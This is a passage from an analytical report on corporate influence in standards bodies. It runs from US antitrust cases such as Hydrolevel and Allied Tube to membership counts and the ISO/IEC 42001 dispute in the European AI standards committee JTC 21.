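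The evidence about loyalty on AI committees is only scattered testimony. Giovannini told the Ada Lovelace Institute that industry representatives tend to interpret vague legal requirements to match what companies already do, even when this goes against the spirit of the law. They may do this out of loyalty or sincere judgment. David Filip, who works on standards strategy for Huawei, said that few organisations other than large companies can pay full-time staff to work on standards. He had no obvious reason to invent this, so it is more persuasive from him than from a campaigner.

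### What participants say about their influence

Interviewees also discussed whose proposals succeed. Saint-Aubin commented on a 60-page standard and found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that six years of work by ANEC changed one line of another standard. Filip said that even industry experts are "lucky" if their contributions appear in one to three lines of the final text, so ANEC's one line may be close to normal for a single participant. But a company with ten participants might get ten times as many lines, and a single line can determine whether a test is compulsory.

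People who lose arguments also tend to remember them, and representatives of publicly funded groups have a reason to stress how badly they need more money. Committee records could settle some of these cases, such as Giovannini's example of household appliances. ANEC gathered evidence from specialists in burns hospitals that the customary limits on surface temperatures were unsafe, but industry representatives on an international committee preferred to keep those limits. Giovannini believed they wanted to avoid the cost of thicker or different materials, and the minutes might show whether they gave another reason.

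Another of Giovannini's examples has some outside support. Representatives of Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers wrote most of a standard on how strongly lift buttons should contrast with the panel around them. The contrast they chose was too low for people with impaired vision. The European Commission, which was outside the committee, declined to cite the standard in the Official Journal because it did not meet the accessibility requirements, so following it did not give manufacturers a legal presumption of conformity.

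## Disputes over packed committees and misused positions

Interviewees such as Giovannini describe disputes from memory and from one side. Courts and appeal bodies can demand documents and hear both sides, so their records show more closely how employees have used committee positions for their employers. These records prove that such misuse happens, but they cannot show how common it is, because a dispute reaches a court or appeal body only if someone discovers what happened, loses enough to complain and can afford to pursue it.

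### A boiler code and a competitor's device

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit, publishes a boiler safety code that 46 US states had adopted by 1982. The code requires heating boilers to have a low-water fuel cutoff, which shuts off the fuel before the boiler runs dry and possibly explodes. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades with a float that fell with the water level. In the mid-1960s, Hydrolevel began selling a fixed probe instead. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so the level can seem to drop below the probe when there is plenty left. Hydrolevel added a short time delay so that the burner wouldn't shut off needlessly.

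In early 1971, an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched from M&M to Hydrolevel. M&M responded by using an ASME procedure that let anyone write in to ask what the code meant. The chair of the relevant subcommittee could answer without consulting the other members by treating the answer as an "unofficial communication".

The Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what happened next. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chair of the subcommittee. He and his colleagues met its chair, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurance company controlled by the conglomerate ITT. ITT bought M&M within the year. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M vice president sent it. ASME's staff secretary followed the usual routine and passed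 it to Hardin to answer. Hardin replied that a cutoff must work "immediately and positively" and that with a time delay there was no assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. The secretary signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's letterhead.

The reasoning was poor because, as the court of appeals pointed out, a cutoff fitted high enough on the boiler could act after a short delay and still stop the fuel in time. M&M still told its salesmen to warn customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

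Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. James had become chair of the subcommittee by the time it considered the complaint in May 1972. The subcommittee voted to confirm the first part of Hardin's answer. ASME then wrote to Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but its letter also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier reply and ended with a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel continued to have trouble selling its device.

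ASME investigated only after the Wall Street Journal reported on the affair in 1974. It decided that all its officials had acted properly, and never discovered that James had helped to write the original question. His part became public when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Without that testimony, ASME's files would have contained a technical question, an answer and an internal investigation that found nothing wrong, so a clean record at another standards body is weak evidence that nothing improper happened there.

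Hydrolevel sued within months, and before the trial it sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value. M&M settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME fought the case and lost, and the trial court ordered it to pay about $7.5 million. The court of appeals found that amount excessive and sent it back for recalculation.

The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the finding that ASME was liable. Five of the six justices held that a standards body is responsible under antitrust law when its volunteers misuse the authority it appears to have given them, even if they act only for their employers' benefit. ASME wanted to be liable only for conduct it had approved. The majority answered that this would reward a standards body for knowing as little as possible about its volunteers. The dissenting justices thought no association could protect itself against this kind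 of fraud, since ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and they feared ASME would stop answering inquiries.

ASME began publishing its written answers so that any subscriber could spot a strange one, and it corrected a few after review. In 2004, Congress exempted standards bodies from triple damages in private antitrust suits if they notify the antitrust authorities of their work. The companies that take part do not get this protection.

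The judgment also contains rare evidence of how an employer valued committee work. In a November 1973 memo, an M&M executive recommended keeping James, citing his skill in getting code-making bodies "to 'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a "planned strategy" and credited it for M&M's market share of more than 70 per cent. Someone arguing for a colleague's job may exaggerate his usefulness, so the memo is poor evidence of what caused the market share. It is much better evidence that M&M deliberately used its seats to win business, which is the kind of proof Carpenter and Moss ask for in any allegation of capture.

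*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), a column from the American Society of Civil Engineers, draws a fairly relaxed lesson from the case. It argues that people with a commercial interest can properly serve on a committee if it is balanced, everyone discloses their interests and all act in good faith. Balance alone would not have stopped Hardin's letter, because the other members of the subcommittee never saw it. Disclosure might have stopped the letter if members had to disclose who wrote the question as well as who employed whom.

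M&M's scheme harmed a competitor and customers who might have preferred the competitor's device, but nobody established that it made boilers more dangerous. The Court also left open how it would treat an honest interpretation of the code that had reasonable safety grounds, so a committee that rejects a product after a real technical argument is in a different position from ASME.

### 230 new voters

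Nine years after James and Hardin acted in secret, the steel industry did much the same thing in a crowded meeting hall. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many US states and cities adopt as law with little or no change. The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubing, called conduit. In 1980, Indian Head began to offer plastic conduit and proposed that the next edition allow it too. The company said plastic was more pliable and cheaper to install, but there was a scientific basis for concern that it might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

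One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal. It then went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could adopt or reject it. Joining the association was easy, and a lawyer for the steel producer Allied Tube told the Supreme Court at the hearing in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988) that anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

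Allied, the largest US producer of steel conduit, planned with other steel companies and sales agents to defeat the proposal. According to the Supreme Court's judgment in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Allied recruited 155 of them, including staff from divisions that did not sell electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The companies paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' membership, registration and attendance, or more than $430 each. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. Few recruits had the documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed if five of the recruits had not voted.

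Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but had not violated them. Indian Head then sued. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no rule, and found that it had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. But the jury also found that Allied had "subverted" the consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which the law triples to $11.4 million. That covered only the market's own response to the exclusion of plastic conduit from the code. Indian Head did not claim for sales it lost because governments had made the code law, so the vote probably cost it more than $3.8 million.

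Allied argued to the Supreme Court that it was immune because US antitrust law does not punish companies for jointly lobbying the government. Allied saw the code as a route to legislation. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two because the association had no official authority and some of its decision-makers had a financial interest in restricting competition. Complying with all the association's rules was no defense if those rules did not prevent such people from biasing the outcome. The majority called the case "close to the line" and limited its decision to companies that exercise decision-making power over a standard. Allied could still lobby legislatures, present accurate scientific evidence to the association, and argue for that evidence vigorously.

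That distinction does not restrict most employer-sponsored participation. A vendor that pays five specialists to argue over an AI standard for three years is doing what the Court said Allied should have done. The ruling also would not help anyone who could not afford to send a delegate to answer those specialists.

The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. The packed vote therefore delayed approval by at least three years, which benefited the steel companies. Whether the delay harmed the public is less clear. If Indian Head was right about the cost, builders lost a cheaper product. But the fear of toxic fumes was genuine, and the association's later approval does not prove that approving plastic for tall buildings in 1981 would have been safe. The association now requires 180 days of membership before a member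 can vote at its technical meeting, which makes last-minute recruitment harder.

### Consultants on a wireless committee

Allied's recruits had an obvious connection to the steel industry, but a dispute in the IEEE, the engineers' association whose standards include Wi-Fi, was about people whose sponsors were not obvious. It arose in the 802.20 working group, which was writing a standard for mobile broadband. Members voted as individuals and earned the right to vote by attending meetings. They were supposed to declare their affiliations, but a consultant could appear independent while a company paid for the work.

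In January 2006, an Intel engineer complained that at least 20 consultants in the IEEE's 802.20 group were improperly voting as a block in favour of Qualcomm, according to IT World Canada. Critics accused the group's chair of being in Qualcomm's pay, and he later disclosed that he was a consultant for the company. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* reports that Qualcomm, in turn, accused Intel and Motorola of stalling 802.20 to protect WiMAX, a competing technology in which both had a large stake. Motorola replied that it only wanted the group to follow the IEEE's rules.

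Steve Mills, who chaired the IEEE's Standards Board, warned members in May and again in June that disclosures of "true affiliations" seemed incomplete and that the group appeared to have "become dominated" (Mills 2006, *Update on IEEE 802.20*). The board suspended the group on 8 June. Mills explained that members had filed appeals since the group began, and that a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency and possible "dominance" (Mills 2006, *Status of 802.20*). The board then asked for evidence. IEEE-SA's *Invitation for submissions* (2006) required respondents to name whoever had paid for their participation.

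Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward* reports that in September the board replaced all the group's officers and dissolved its balloting groups. The board also closed a loophole that consultants could have used. A letter to members from IEEE 802, the committee above the working group, defined an affiliation as any person or organisation that financially or materially supported someone's participation, directly or indirectly. Members also had to name the ultimate owner of each sponsor. Confidentiality agreements did not exempt them from disclosure, and members who made a false declaration could lose their right to participate, as could colleagues with the same sponsor.

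Finding neutral people to enforce this was difficult. Seven of the 18 executive committee members named in IEEE 802's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* stood aside because they had a conflict or chose to recuse themselves. The board asked the other 11 to watch for companies deliberately blocking a standard as well as companies trying to push one through, treating Qualcomm's complaint as seriously as Intel's.

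Concerns about dominance continued after disclosure, and in July 2007 the overseers gave each company or other organisation a single vote, however many people it sent. The group then accepted the new draft and sent it to a ballot, according to Microwave Journal's *IEEE Modifies Balloting Procedures in IEEE 802.20*.

The change left people without a company behind them with far less say than an engineer at Intel. In the final ballot, every organisation on the list had one vote, but about 30 consultants, independents and others, including one listed as "unemployed - retired", shared a single vote. Under IEEE 802's *802.20 Sponsor Ballot Procedure*, one member's disapproval with a comment counted as the disapproval of the entire bloc, so a single consultant could outweigh all the members who approved.

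This case is weaker evidence than the two judgments. In its published decisions, the IEEE referred to "possible" dominance and named no company that dominated the group, and no court heard witnesses. But the decisions do show that the board considered hidden sponsorship serious enough to remove every officer. They also show how hard it may be for a standards body to find out who is paying its members. JTC 21's platform, which shows only the national body that appointed an expert, would not reveal an arrangement like the one the Intel engineer alleged.

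### Late arrivals on national committees

Giving each organisation one vote does not limit a company's influence if the company can bring in other organisations. Microsoft's campaign for its Office Open XML (OOXML) document format showed how this could work in ISO and IEC. Some governments were starting to prefer open standards when buying software, and a rival format, OpenDocument, already had ISO's approval. Microsoft had Ecma, an industry association, standardise its format. Ecma then submitted the 6,000-page text for a fast-track vote in JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, which includes SC 42.

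To pass, a text needed the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that voted, with no more than a quarter of all national votes against it. Around ten countries became participating members shortly before the vote. National committees could also admit new members at short notice. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee just before it voted yes in August 2007. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, but called this a mistake and said it had corrected it. As in the Allied case, recruiting the voters did not itself break a rule. Sweden's standards body annulled the vote only because one participant had voted more than once.

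OOXML failed its vote in September 2007, with 53 per cent of participating countries in favour and 26 per cent of all votes against. National bodies had sent in thousands of comments, and delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to consider about 1,000 proposed responses. They decided most of these by a written vote without discussion. Countries could then change their votes, and the text passed with 75 per cent in favour and 14 per cent against. Norway's standards body voted yes although most of its committee was opposed, and 13 of the committee's 23 members later resigned.

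Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but the management boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals, and ISO published the standard in November 2008. Responsibility for maintaining it moved from Ecma to a JTC 1 subcommittee. Although the recruitment in Sweden is well documented, its effect on the final result is not. Sweden's September vote was annulled, and the format passed six months later. Some countries may have changed their votes because the text had improved, and Microsoft's competitors, particularly IBM, also lobbied national bodies.

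### Winning by staying away

Companies that prefer to have no standard do not need to recruit anyone. In 2011, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, set up a group to standardise Do Not Track, a signal that a browser sends to tell websites that the user does not want to be tracked. Sending the signal was technically simple, but agreeing on what a website had to do when it received one was hard. Advertising companies, browser makers, academics and privacy groups all took part, so web users had capable advocates in the group.

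The W3C works by consensus and normally wants evidence that developers are using a specification before it becomes a full standard. Advertisers could therefore hold up a standard by refusing to agree to it or refusing to adopt it, and they did both. In 2012, Microsoft announced that its browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertising companies objected that the signal would no longer express a user's choice, and Yahoo said it would ignore signals from that browser. In July 2013, the group's chairs rejected the advertising industry's proposal for what the standard should require, and two months later the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry association, left the group. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the specification or planned to.

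Nobody found that the advertisers had broken a rule, and they were not solely responsible for the failure. Privacy advocates also refused compromises that they thought would permit too much tracking, and Microsoft's decision gave websites a respectable reason to ignore the signal. But deadlock hurt the privacy groups more. Without a standard, advertisers could continue the tracking that those groups had come to stop, so in theory the advertisers never needed to concede.

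A later signal, Global Privacy Control, has had more effect in California, where the law requires many businesses to treat it as a request not to sell personal data. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's accusations that it had ignored such requests, among other things. Once the AI Act's duties apply, they will likewise bind vendors that ignore the standards.

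## Counts of who sits on AI standards committees

The IEEE eventually made the members of its wireless group declare who paid them. JTC 21 does not publish its members' employers, so counts have to rely on public profiles or on what members report. Two counts from early 2025 used these methods and seem to contradict each other. A campaign group found that most of the members it could identify came from companies and consultancies. The Commission says the committee's own questionnaire found that a majority came from elsewhere.

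### 143 names from public profiles

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, gives the more detailed count. The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 or whom other users clearly described as involved, and found a few more through speaker profiles for talks and conferences. The search produced 143 names.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
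| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| None of these | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55 per cent combines companies and consultancies. The group does not break down the remaining 29 people, who could include government officials and staff of national standards bodies.

More than half of the 54 company employees worked for European companies, in industries from telecoms to medical devices, and most of those companies had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter of the 54, or just under a tenth of all 143 people, worked for US corporations. Microsoft and IBM had four each and Amazon had two. All four people from Chinese companies worked for Huawei. The biggest technology companies therefore did not dominate by headcount. The claim that they dominate the work rests on what insiders told the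 group about who is active.

A company employee also need not represent a vendor. DEKRA, which had two people on the list, sells testing and inspection services.

Counting former employees would make the largest companies look more prominent. Corporate Europe Observatory found six people who had left IBM after a long time there. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* lists at least three members for Google, apparently by adding two recent employees to one current one. Neither figure shows whether former employees still share their old employer's opinions.

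Several sources told the group that its list seemed accurate, though the group could not confirm every name. It saw no reason to assume that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online, which seems too optimistic. Consultants have more to gain than civil servants from advertising a seat on JTC 21, because it can win them clients. Some companies may also discourage their staff from discussing committee work in public. The list could therefore be skewed in either direction, though an excess of consultants seems the most likely error.

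### The committee's own questionnaire

The trade union confederation ETUC chairs JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. In March 2025 the group sent committee members and experts a questionnaire about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented, according to ETUC (2025). The group planned to compare the answers with attendance at the committee's plenary meetings.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that, according to the questionnaire results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. Thirteen months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It had no official figures then, so the earlier statement was probably an impression, which the questionnaire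 may have corrected.

The Commission did not give the Ombudsman a breakdown or a response rate. ETUC's September 2025 newsletter said that the task group had shared the results within the committee in August and that a synthesis would appear in the next issue. The November issue contained no synthesis, and the December issue listed the questionnaire's topics but gave no figures. The full results are on an online platform that only members and a few officials can open. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "more than half" means 51 per cent or 70 per cent.

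The response rate matters because people who feel outnumbered may be more willing to answer a survey about inclusiveness. Suppose that 110 of 200 members work for companies or consultancies. If 40 per cent of them and 60 per cent of the other 90 reply, the task group receives 44 replies from industry and 54 from others. Industry would then appear to be a minority on a committee where it has a majority. The survey could also overstate industry's share, since people whose employers pay them to work on standards have more time to fill in forms.

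### How both counts can be right

The disagreement may be largely about consultants. The Ombudsman had asked the Commission how many people came from industry, private consultancies, other private entities, public authorities, civil society and academia. The Commission answered with one combined figure that included "independents" and did not mention consultancies. Someone who works alone and sells advice on AI regulation could reasonably call herself independent in a questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory would probably list her under consultancies.

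In the group's own figures, industry's share is 55 per cent if consultants count as industry and 38 per cent if they count as independent. If they are left out, 54 of the remaining 119 people, or 45 per cent, are company employees.

Counts of committee members would be better if they listed consultants separately and named their clients. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the list, and outsiders can't tell which clients, if any, they spoke for. Some of the group's sources suggested that large corporations pay consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the corporations have no office. Those sources are anonymous, but the complaint about Qualcomm's consultants at the IEEE was similar. Consultants' own interests can also conflict with a vendor's, since a firm that sells help with compliance may earn more from a long, demanding standard than from a short,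 lenient one.

Reclassifying consultants alone would not reconcile the two counts. A majority for the Commission's four categories would be 72 of the 143 people. Academia, think tanks and civil society account for 36, so another 36 would have to come from the 24 consultants and the 29 people outside the named categories. Even if all 29 were officials or independents, at least seven consultants would also have to count as independent. This is possible, but it requires a generous reading of the list.

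The two counts also covered different people. The Commission said in January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, and later that year the ITU reported more than 300. The table shows the lowest and highest possible shares, assuming everyone on the LinkedIn list was a member.

| Assumed membership | Members not identified | Companies only | Companies and consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|
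| 143 | 0 | 38% | 55% |
| 200 | 57 | 27% to 56% | 39% to 68% |
| 300 | 157 | 18% to 70% | 26% to 78% |

The ends of each range are unlikely, because they assume that either none or all of the unidentified members came from industry. But companies and consultancies would lose their majority if the unidentified members were only somewhat less likely to work for them than those identified, as might be the case if officials and academics advertise their membership less. With 200 members, companies and consultancies would fall below half if they supplied no more than 21 of the 57 missing people, or 37 per cent. With 300 members, they would fall below half if they supplied no more than 71 of the missing 157, or 45 per cent.

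The committee was also growing. According to ETUC, more than 100 people attended its plenary meeting in February 2024 and over 160 attended in May 2025. About 200 registered for the November 2025 meeting. Slides from JTC 21's secretariat, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), mention many new experts with no experience of drafting standards. The questionnaire may therefore have reached people who joined after the LinkedIn search.

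Both counts imply that companies' own employees are a minority of JTC 21. Whether industry as a whole has a majority depends on how one classifies consultants and on the members outsiders cannot identify. The LinkedIn count is easier to check because its method and categories are public, but the questionnaire could be more accurate if most members answered it.

### National committees

The national mirror committees matter more for the formal votes, and a few national bodies publish lists of their members. Corporate Europe Observatory analysed the lists for France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which still belongs to CEN and CENELEC. The company shares below come from Kroet.

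| Country | Listed members | Companies | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Not given | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 50% | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

These counts are more reliable than the one for JTC 21 because they come from official lists. Only two of the 89 British members represented civil society, while about a quarter worked for large corporations or multinationals, including Amazon, Google, Huawei, IBM, Microsoft and Meta. The Dutch list had more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. It is unclear whether the company figures include consultants. Also, three countries that publish their lists may not be typical of the 34 in CEN and CENELEC.

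Company employees also represent some countries. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's. About 22 European countries sent people to the November 2025 plenary, so three delegations would be roughly one in seven. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee agreed, not their own. But one JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that delegates can influence a meeting by how they abstain or by asking for clarification at the right moment.

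Microsoft also hosted the February 2024 plenary at its Dublin office with Ireland's national body. The Commission saw nothing unusual in this, since national bodies take turns organising the meetings and choosing the venue, and the next one took place at the University of Bath. Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November.

### Seven countries and one line manager

A delegate's country may not show whom the delegate works for. For example, an Italian engineer who works for Google in Dublin and joins a committee through Ireland's national body would appear as Italian in a survey of nationality, Irish on the committee's platform, and American in a count by company headquarters.

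Participants in JTC 21 meetings hear a speaker's name and country but not the employer, which matters most when a multinational has staff in several national delegations. One anonymous expert described to Corporate Europe Observatory seeing people from seven countries raise their hands together and express very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until one realised that "they all have the same line manager".

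If seven of the 20 people in a meeting share an employer and the other 13 each have a different one, the seven make up 35 per cent of the participants but work for only one of the 14 employers. A convenor may then think that an objection has support in seven countries when it comes from a single company.

The story of the line manager comes from one unnamed person, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw experts defend comments from colleagues at the same company who were representing another country, which gives the story some support. But colleagues may agree without instructions from their employer.

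Other members could sometimes work out the connection for themselves. The European Commission says that all members can open the membership list, which includes contact details. A company email address would usually reveal a member's employer, but a consultant's address would not reveal a client. The committee's code of conduct bars members from telling outsiders another participant's identity or affiliation without consent, unless the official minutes already include it.

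According to ETUC, some non-profit organisations, such as SaferAI, attended the November 2025 plenary as part of their national delegations, so a count of the civil society organisations with their own seats would miss them. But few such organisations can be present in many countries at once. In a presentation in CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), ETUC explained that it can vote only through the national bodies and doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 countries. It had about 14 to 17 experts on technical committees for all subjects, from face masks to AI.

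### Who leads the international committee

JTC 21 has often adopted texts from SC 42, its international counterpart. According to the list in ETUC's newsletter, eight of the 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by May 2025 came from ISO and IEC. None of the 11 was a harmonised standard, but they include basic texts on terminology, risk management and bias.

Company employees held several of SC 42's senior posts in January 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A vice president of Huawei's research and development arm chaired the committee. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened working groups, as did a consultant who had worked for Microsoft for 17 years. The US national standards body, ANSI, ran the secretariat in October 2024 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). People from rival companies and countries therefore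 shared the senior posts, but their rivalry would probably do little to protect a requirement that all of them disliked.

The group did not count the members of SC 42's national delegations, including those from the US and China. People who had worked on both committees gave the group their impression that JTC 21 was more diverse and that Big Tech supplied nearly everyone at the international level.

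For figures on ISO, the group used a 2004 study of participation in ISO's standards work, published well before SC 42 existed. Industry and consultants together made up half of the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. The share for industry and consultants is close to the 55 per cent on the LinkedIn list for JTC 21, while civil society's share on that list is three times the 2004 figure for non-governmental organisations. The comparison is loose, because the 2004 study covered ISO's work on all subjects and may have classified people differently. Still, it suggests that a large industry presence is normal in standards work and did not begin with AI.

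### Many members and few writers

Most members of a standards committee do little of the drafting. National committees can have dozens of members on paper, or more than a hundred. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that in practice about 20 people kept track of the work and "maximum five" actually wrote standards. This is one person's estimate for one country.

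If it is roughly right, the share of members who work for companies is a poor measure of how much of the work they do. For example, a committee of 100 people might include 45 who work for companies. If five of those 45 work on standards full time, for 40 hours a week, and the other 95 members average half an hour a week, company employees would be a minority of the members but supply 89 per cent of the hours.

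Work in JTC 21 may be more evenly distributed than that. Corporate Europe Observatory, which had good reason to stress industry's dominance, reported that the few civil society members were very active in the working groups. The European Commission says the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups, though the environmental organisation ECOS seems only to monitor the work. Small Business Standards convenes the group responsible for risk and quality management. A few committed people from such organisations could therefore have much more influence than their 9 per cent share of the LinkedIn list suggests.

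Counts of hours or comments would be better evidence than counts of members. The questionnaire asked members how much time they spent, so the task group could compare the hours that companies, consultancies and others contribute. In 2025, the drafts received more than 1,300 comments on risk management and more than 1,100 on quality management. ETUC's newsletter gives these totals but does not show who submitted the comments.

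In autumn 2024, JTC 21's chair published a dashboard of the committee's projects, in which Corporate Europe Observatory found seven ISO/IEC standards with a listed editor. Six of the seven editors were company representatives. Microsoft employees edited two of the standards and an IBM employee edited one. The sample is small, and the standards without a listed editor might have a different mix of editors. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, for SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for it.

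## Whose positions prevailed in the AI drafts

JTC 21's best-documented dispute centred on ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that a Microsoft employee edited for both committees. The committee's working papers are confidential, so outsiders can't compare each member's comments with the final wording. But they can follow this dispute to its end because the Commission ruled on it and later explained the ruling in writing.

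### The push for ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Some people wanted JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. "There was a big push from the US, from Big Tech," an anonymous expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory. The expert did not name the companies or give their reasons.

Someone could have supported using the international standard in Europe without wanting weak rules. The text was finished, and the European committee was short of time. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that give priority to international standards, provided these meet European legal and market requirements. A company that sells worldwide would also have needed only one management system.

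JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, thought ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act well, because the standard deals with an organisation and its processes while the Act deals with products. His objection is weaker for Article 17 than for the rest of the Act, because the quality management system it requires is a set of processes. The more serious problem was what the company had to manage.

ISO usually defines risk by its effect on an organisation's own objectives. That effect can be good or bad, so a missed business opportunity counts as a risk too. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

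In a hypothetical case, a vendor discovers that its hiring software wrongly rejects 2,000 applicants a year, at a cost of €1,000 to each. Fixing the fault would cost €500,000. The vendor estimates a 5 per cent chance of legal claims costing it €4 million, which is an expected loss of €200,000. If it considers only its own objectives, it saves an expected €300,000 by leaving the fault alone. Under the Act's definition, it has to start instead from the €2 million that the applicants lose.

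ISO/IEC 42001 is less one-sided than this example, because it also requires companies to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. But a company can consider those effects and still weigh them against its own goals. The anonymous expert said the ISO definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights".

The definition does not seem to have been written to weaken the AI Act. ISO used it in management standards long before anyone proposed the Act, and according to the same expert, nobody in SC 42 challenged it until JTC 21 considered it as a basis for regulation. The companies that pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe may have understood the advantage, but Carpenter and Moss's tests of capture require evidence that they did.

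### The European replacement

By January 2025, the European Commission had publicly objected to ISO's notion of risk, in a written reply to Corporate Europe Observatory. It later confirmed to the Ombudsman that it had ruled out the standard.

JTC 21 had meanwhile started its own standard, prEN 18286. The anonymous expert described a compromise in which members would go through the text line by line, following international standards except where they had to depart from them. The October 2025 draft (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18286*, 2025) seems to reflect this. Its contents list has separate definitions for management systems and for the AI Act, and the management-system terms take up about six pages.

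Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year. The Commission made its request in May 2023, and approval of the new project came 17 months later, in October 2024, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The dispute probably did not cause the whole delay, since ISO and IEC did not publish ISO/IEC 42001 until December 2023 and the AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024.

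Some interviewees suspected that large technology companies were delaying JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level. They gave no direct evidence, and the later timetable doesn't fit the suspicion especially well. Quality management was the first of the requested subjects to have a finished standard, 21 months after the project's approval, despite the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. That dispute alone therefore doesn't explain the delays to the other drafts.

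Trade unions had a chance to influence the replacement. ETUC's task force on AI standards met on 13 June 2025 to prepare joint comments on the quality and risk management drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ETUC reported that the working group unanimously agreed on the quality management text on 14 October. The public record doesn't show how many of the unions' comments the group accepted, or whether company delegates were satisfied with the text or had merely stopped objecting.

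EN 18286 has been in force as a harmonised standard since October 2026, but the supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 got part of what they wanted. CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry as an ordinary European standard from November 2025 to February 2026. ETUC explained that it did not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements and that EN 18286 was to be the harmonised standard. Companies can still use ISO/IEC 42001 to reassure customers, but following it does not give them the legal benefit its supporters had wanted.

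### Recommendations, first drafts and shared employers

Critics make three broader claims about how companies shape AI standards. The first is that SC 42 prefers recommendations, which companies may ignore, to requirements, which they must meet to claim that they follow the standard. The anonymous expert blamed lobbying by technology companies and said that "requirements cost industry a lot of money". Hallensleben, speaking on the record, said more cautiously that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements.

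Published lists of SC 42's work offer some support. ETUC's November 2025 newsletter names about 30 of the committee's documents, of which six have "guidance" in the title and two have "requirements". Titles are a crude measure, and the newsletter selected documents of interest to civil society. The two committees' drafts on human oversight are better evidence. SC 42's draft, ISO/IEC 42105, provides guidance, while the scope of JTC 21's draft, which was then part of prEN 18229-1, covers requirements as well as guidance.

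But the claim does not apply to ISO/IEC 42001, the most contested SC 42 text, because it contains requirements that auditors can certify companies against. A company could, however, meet every requirement and still fall short of the Act. The preference for guidance in other texts may also have a simpler cause than lobbying, since countries with very different laws can agree on advice more easily than on obligations.

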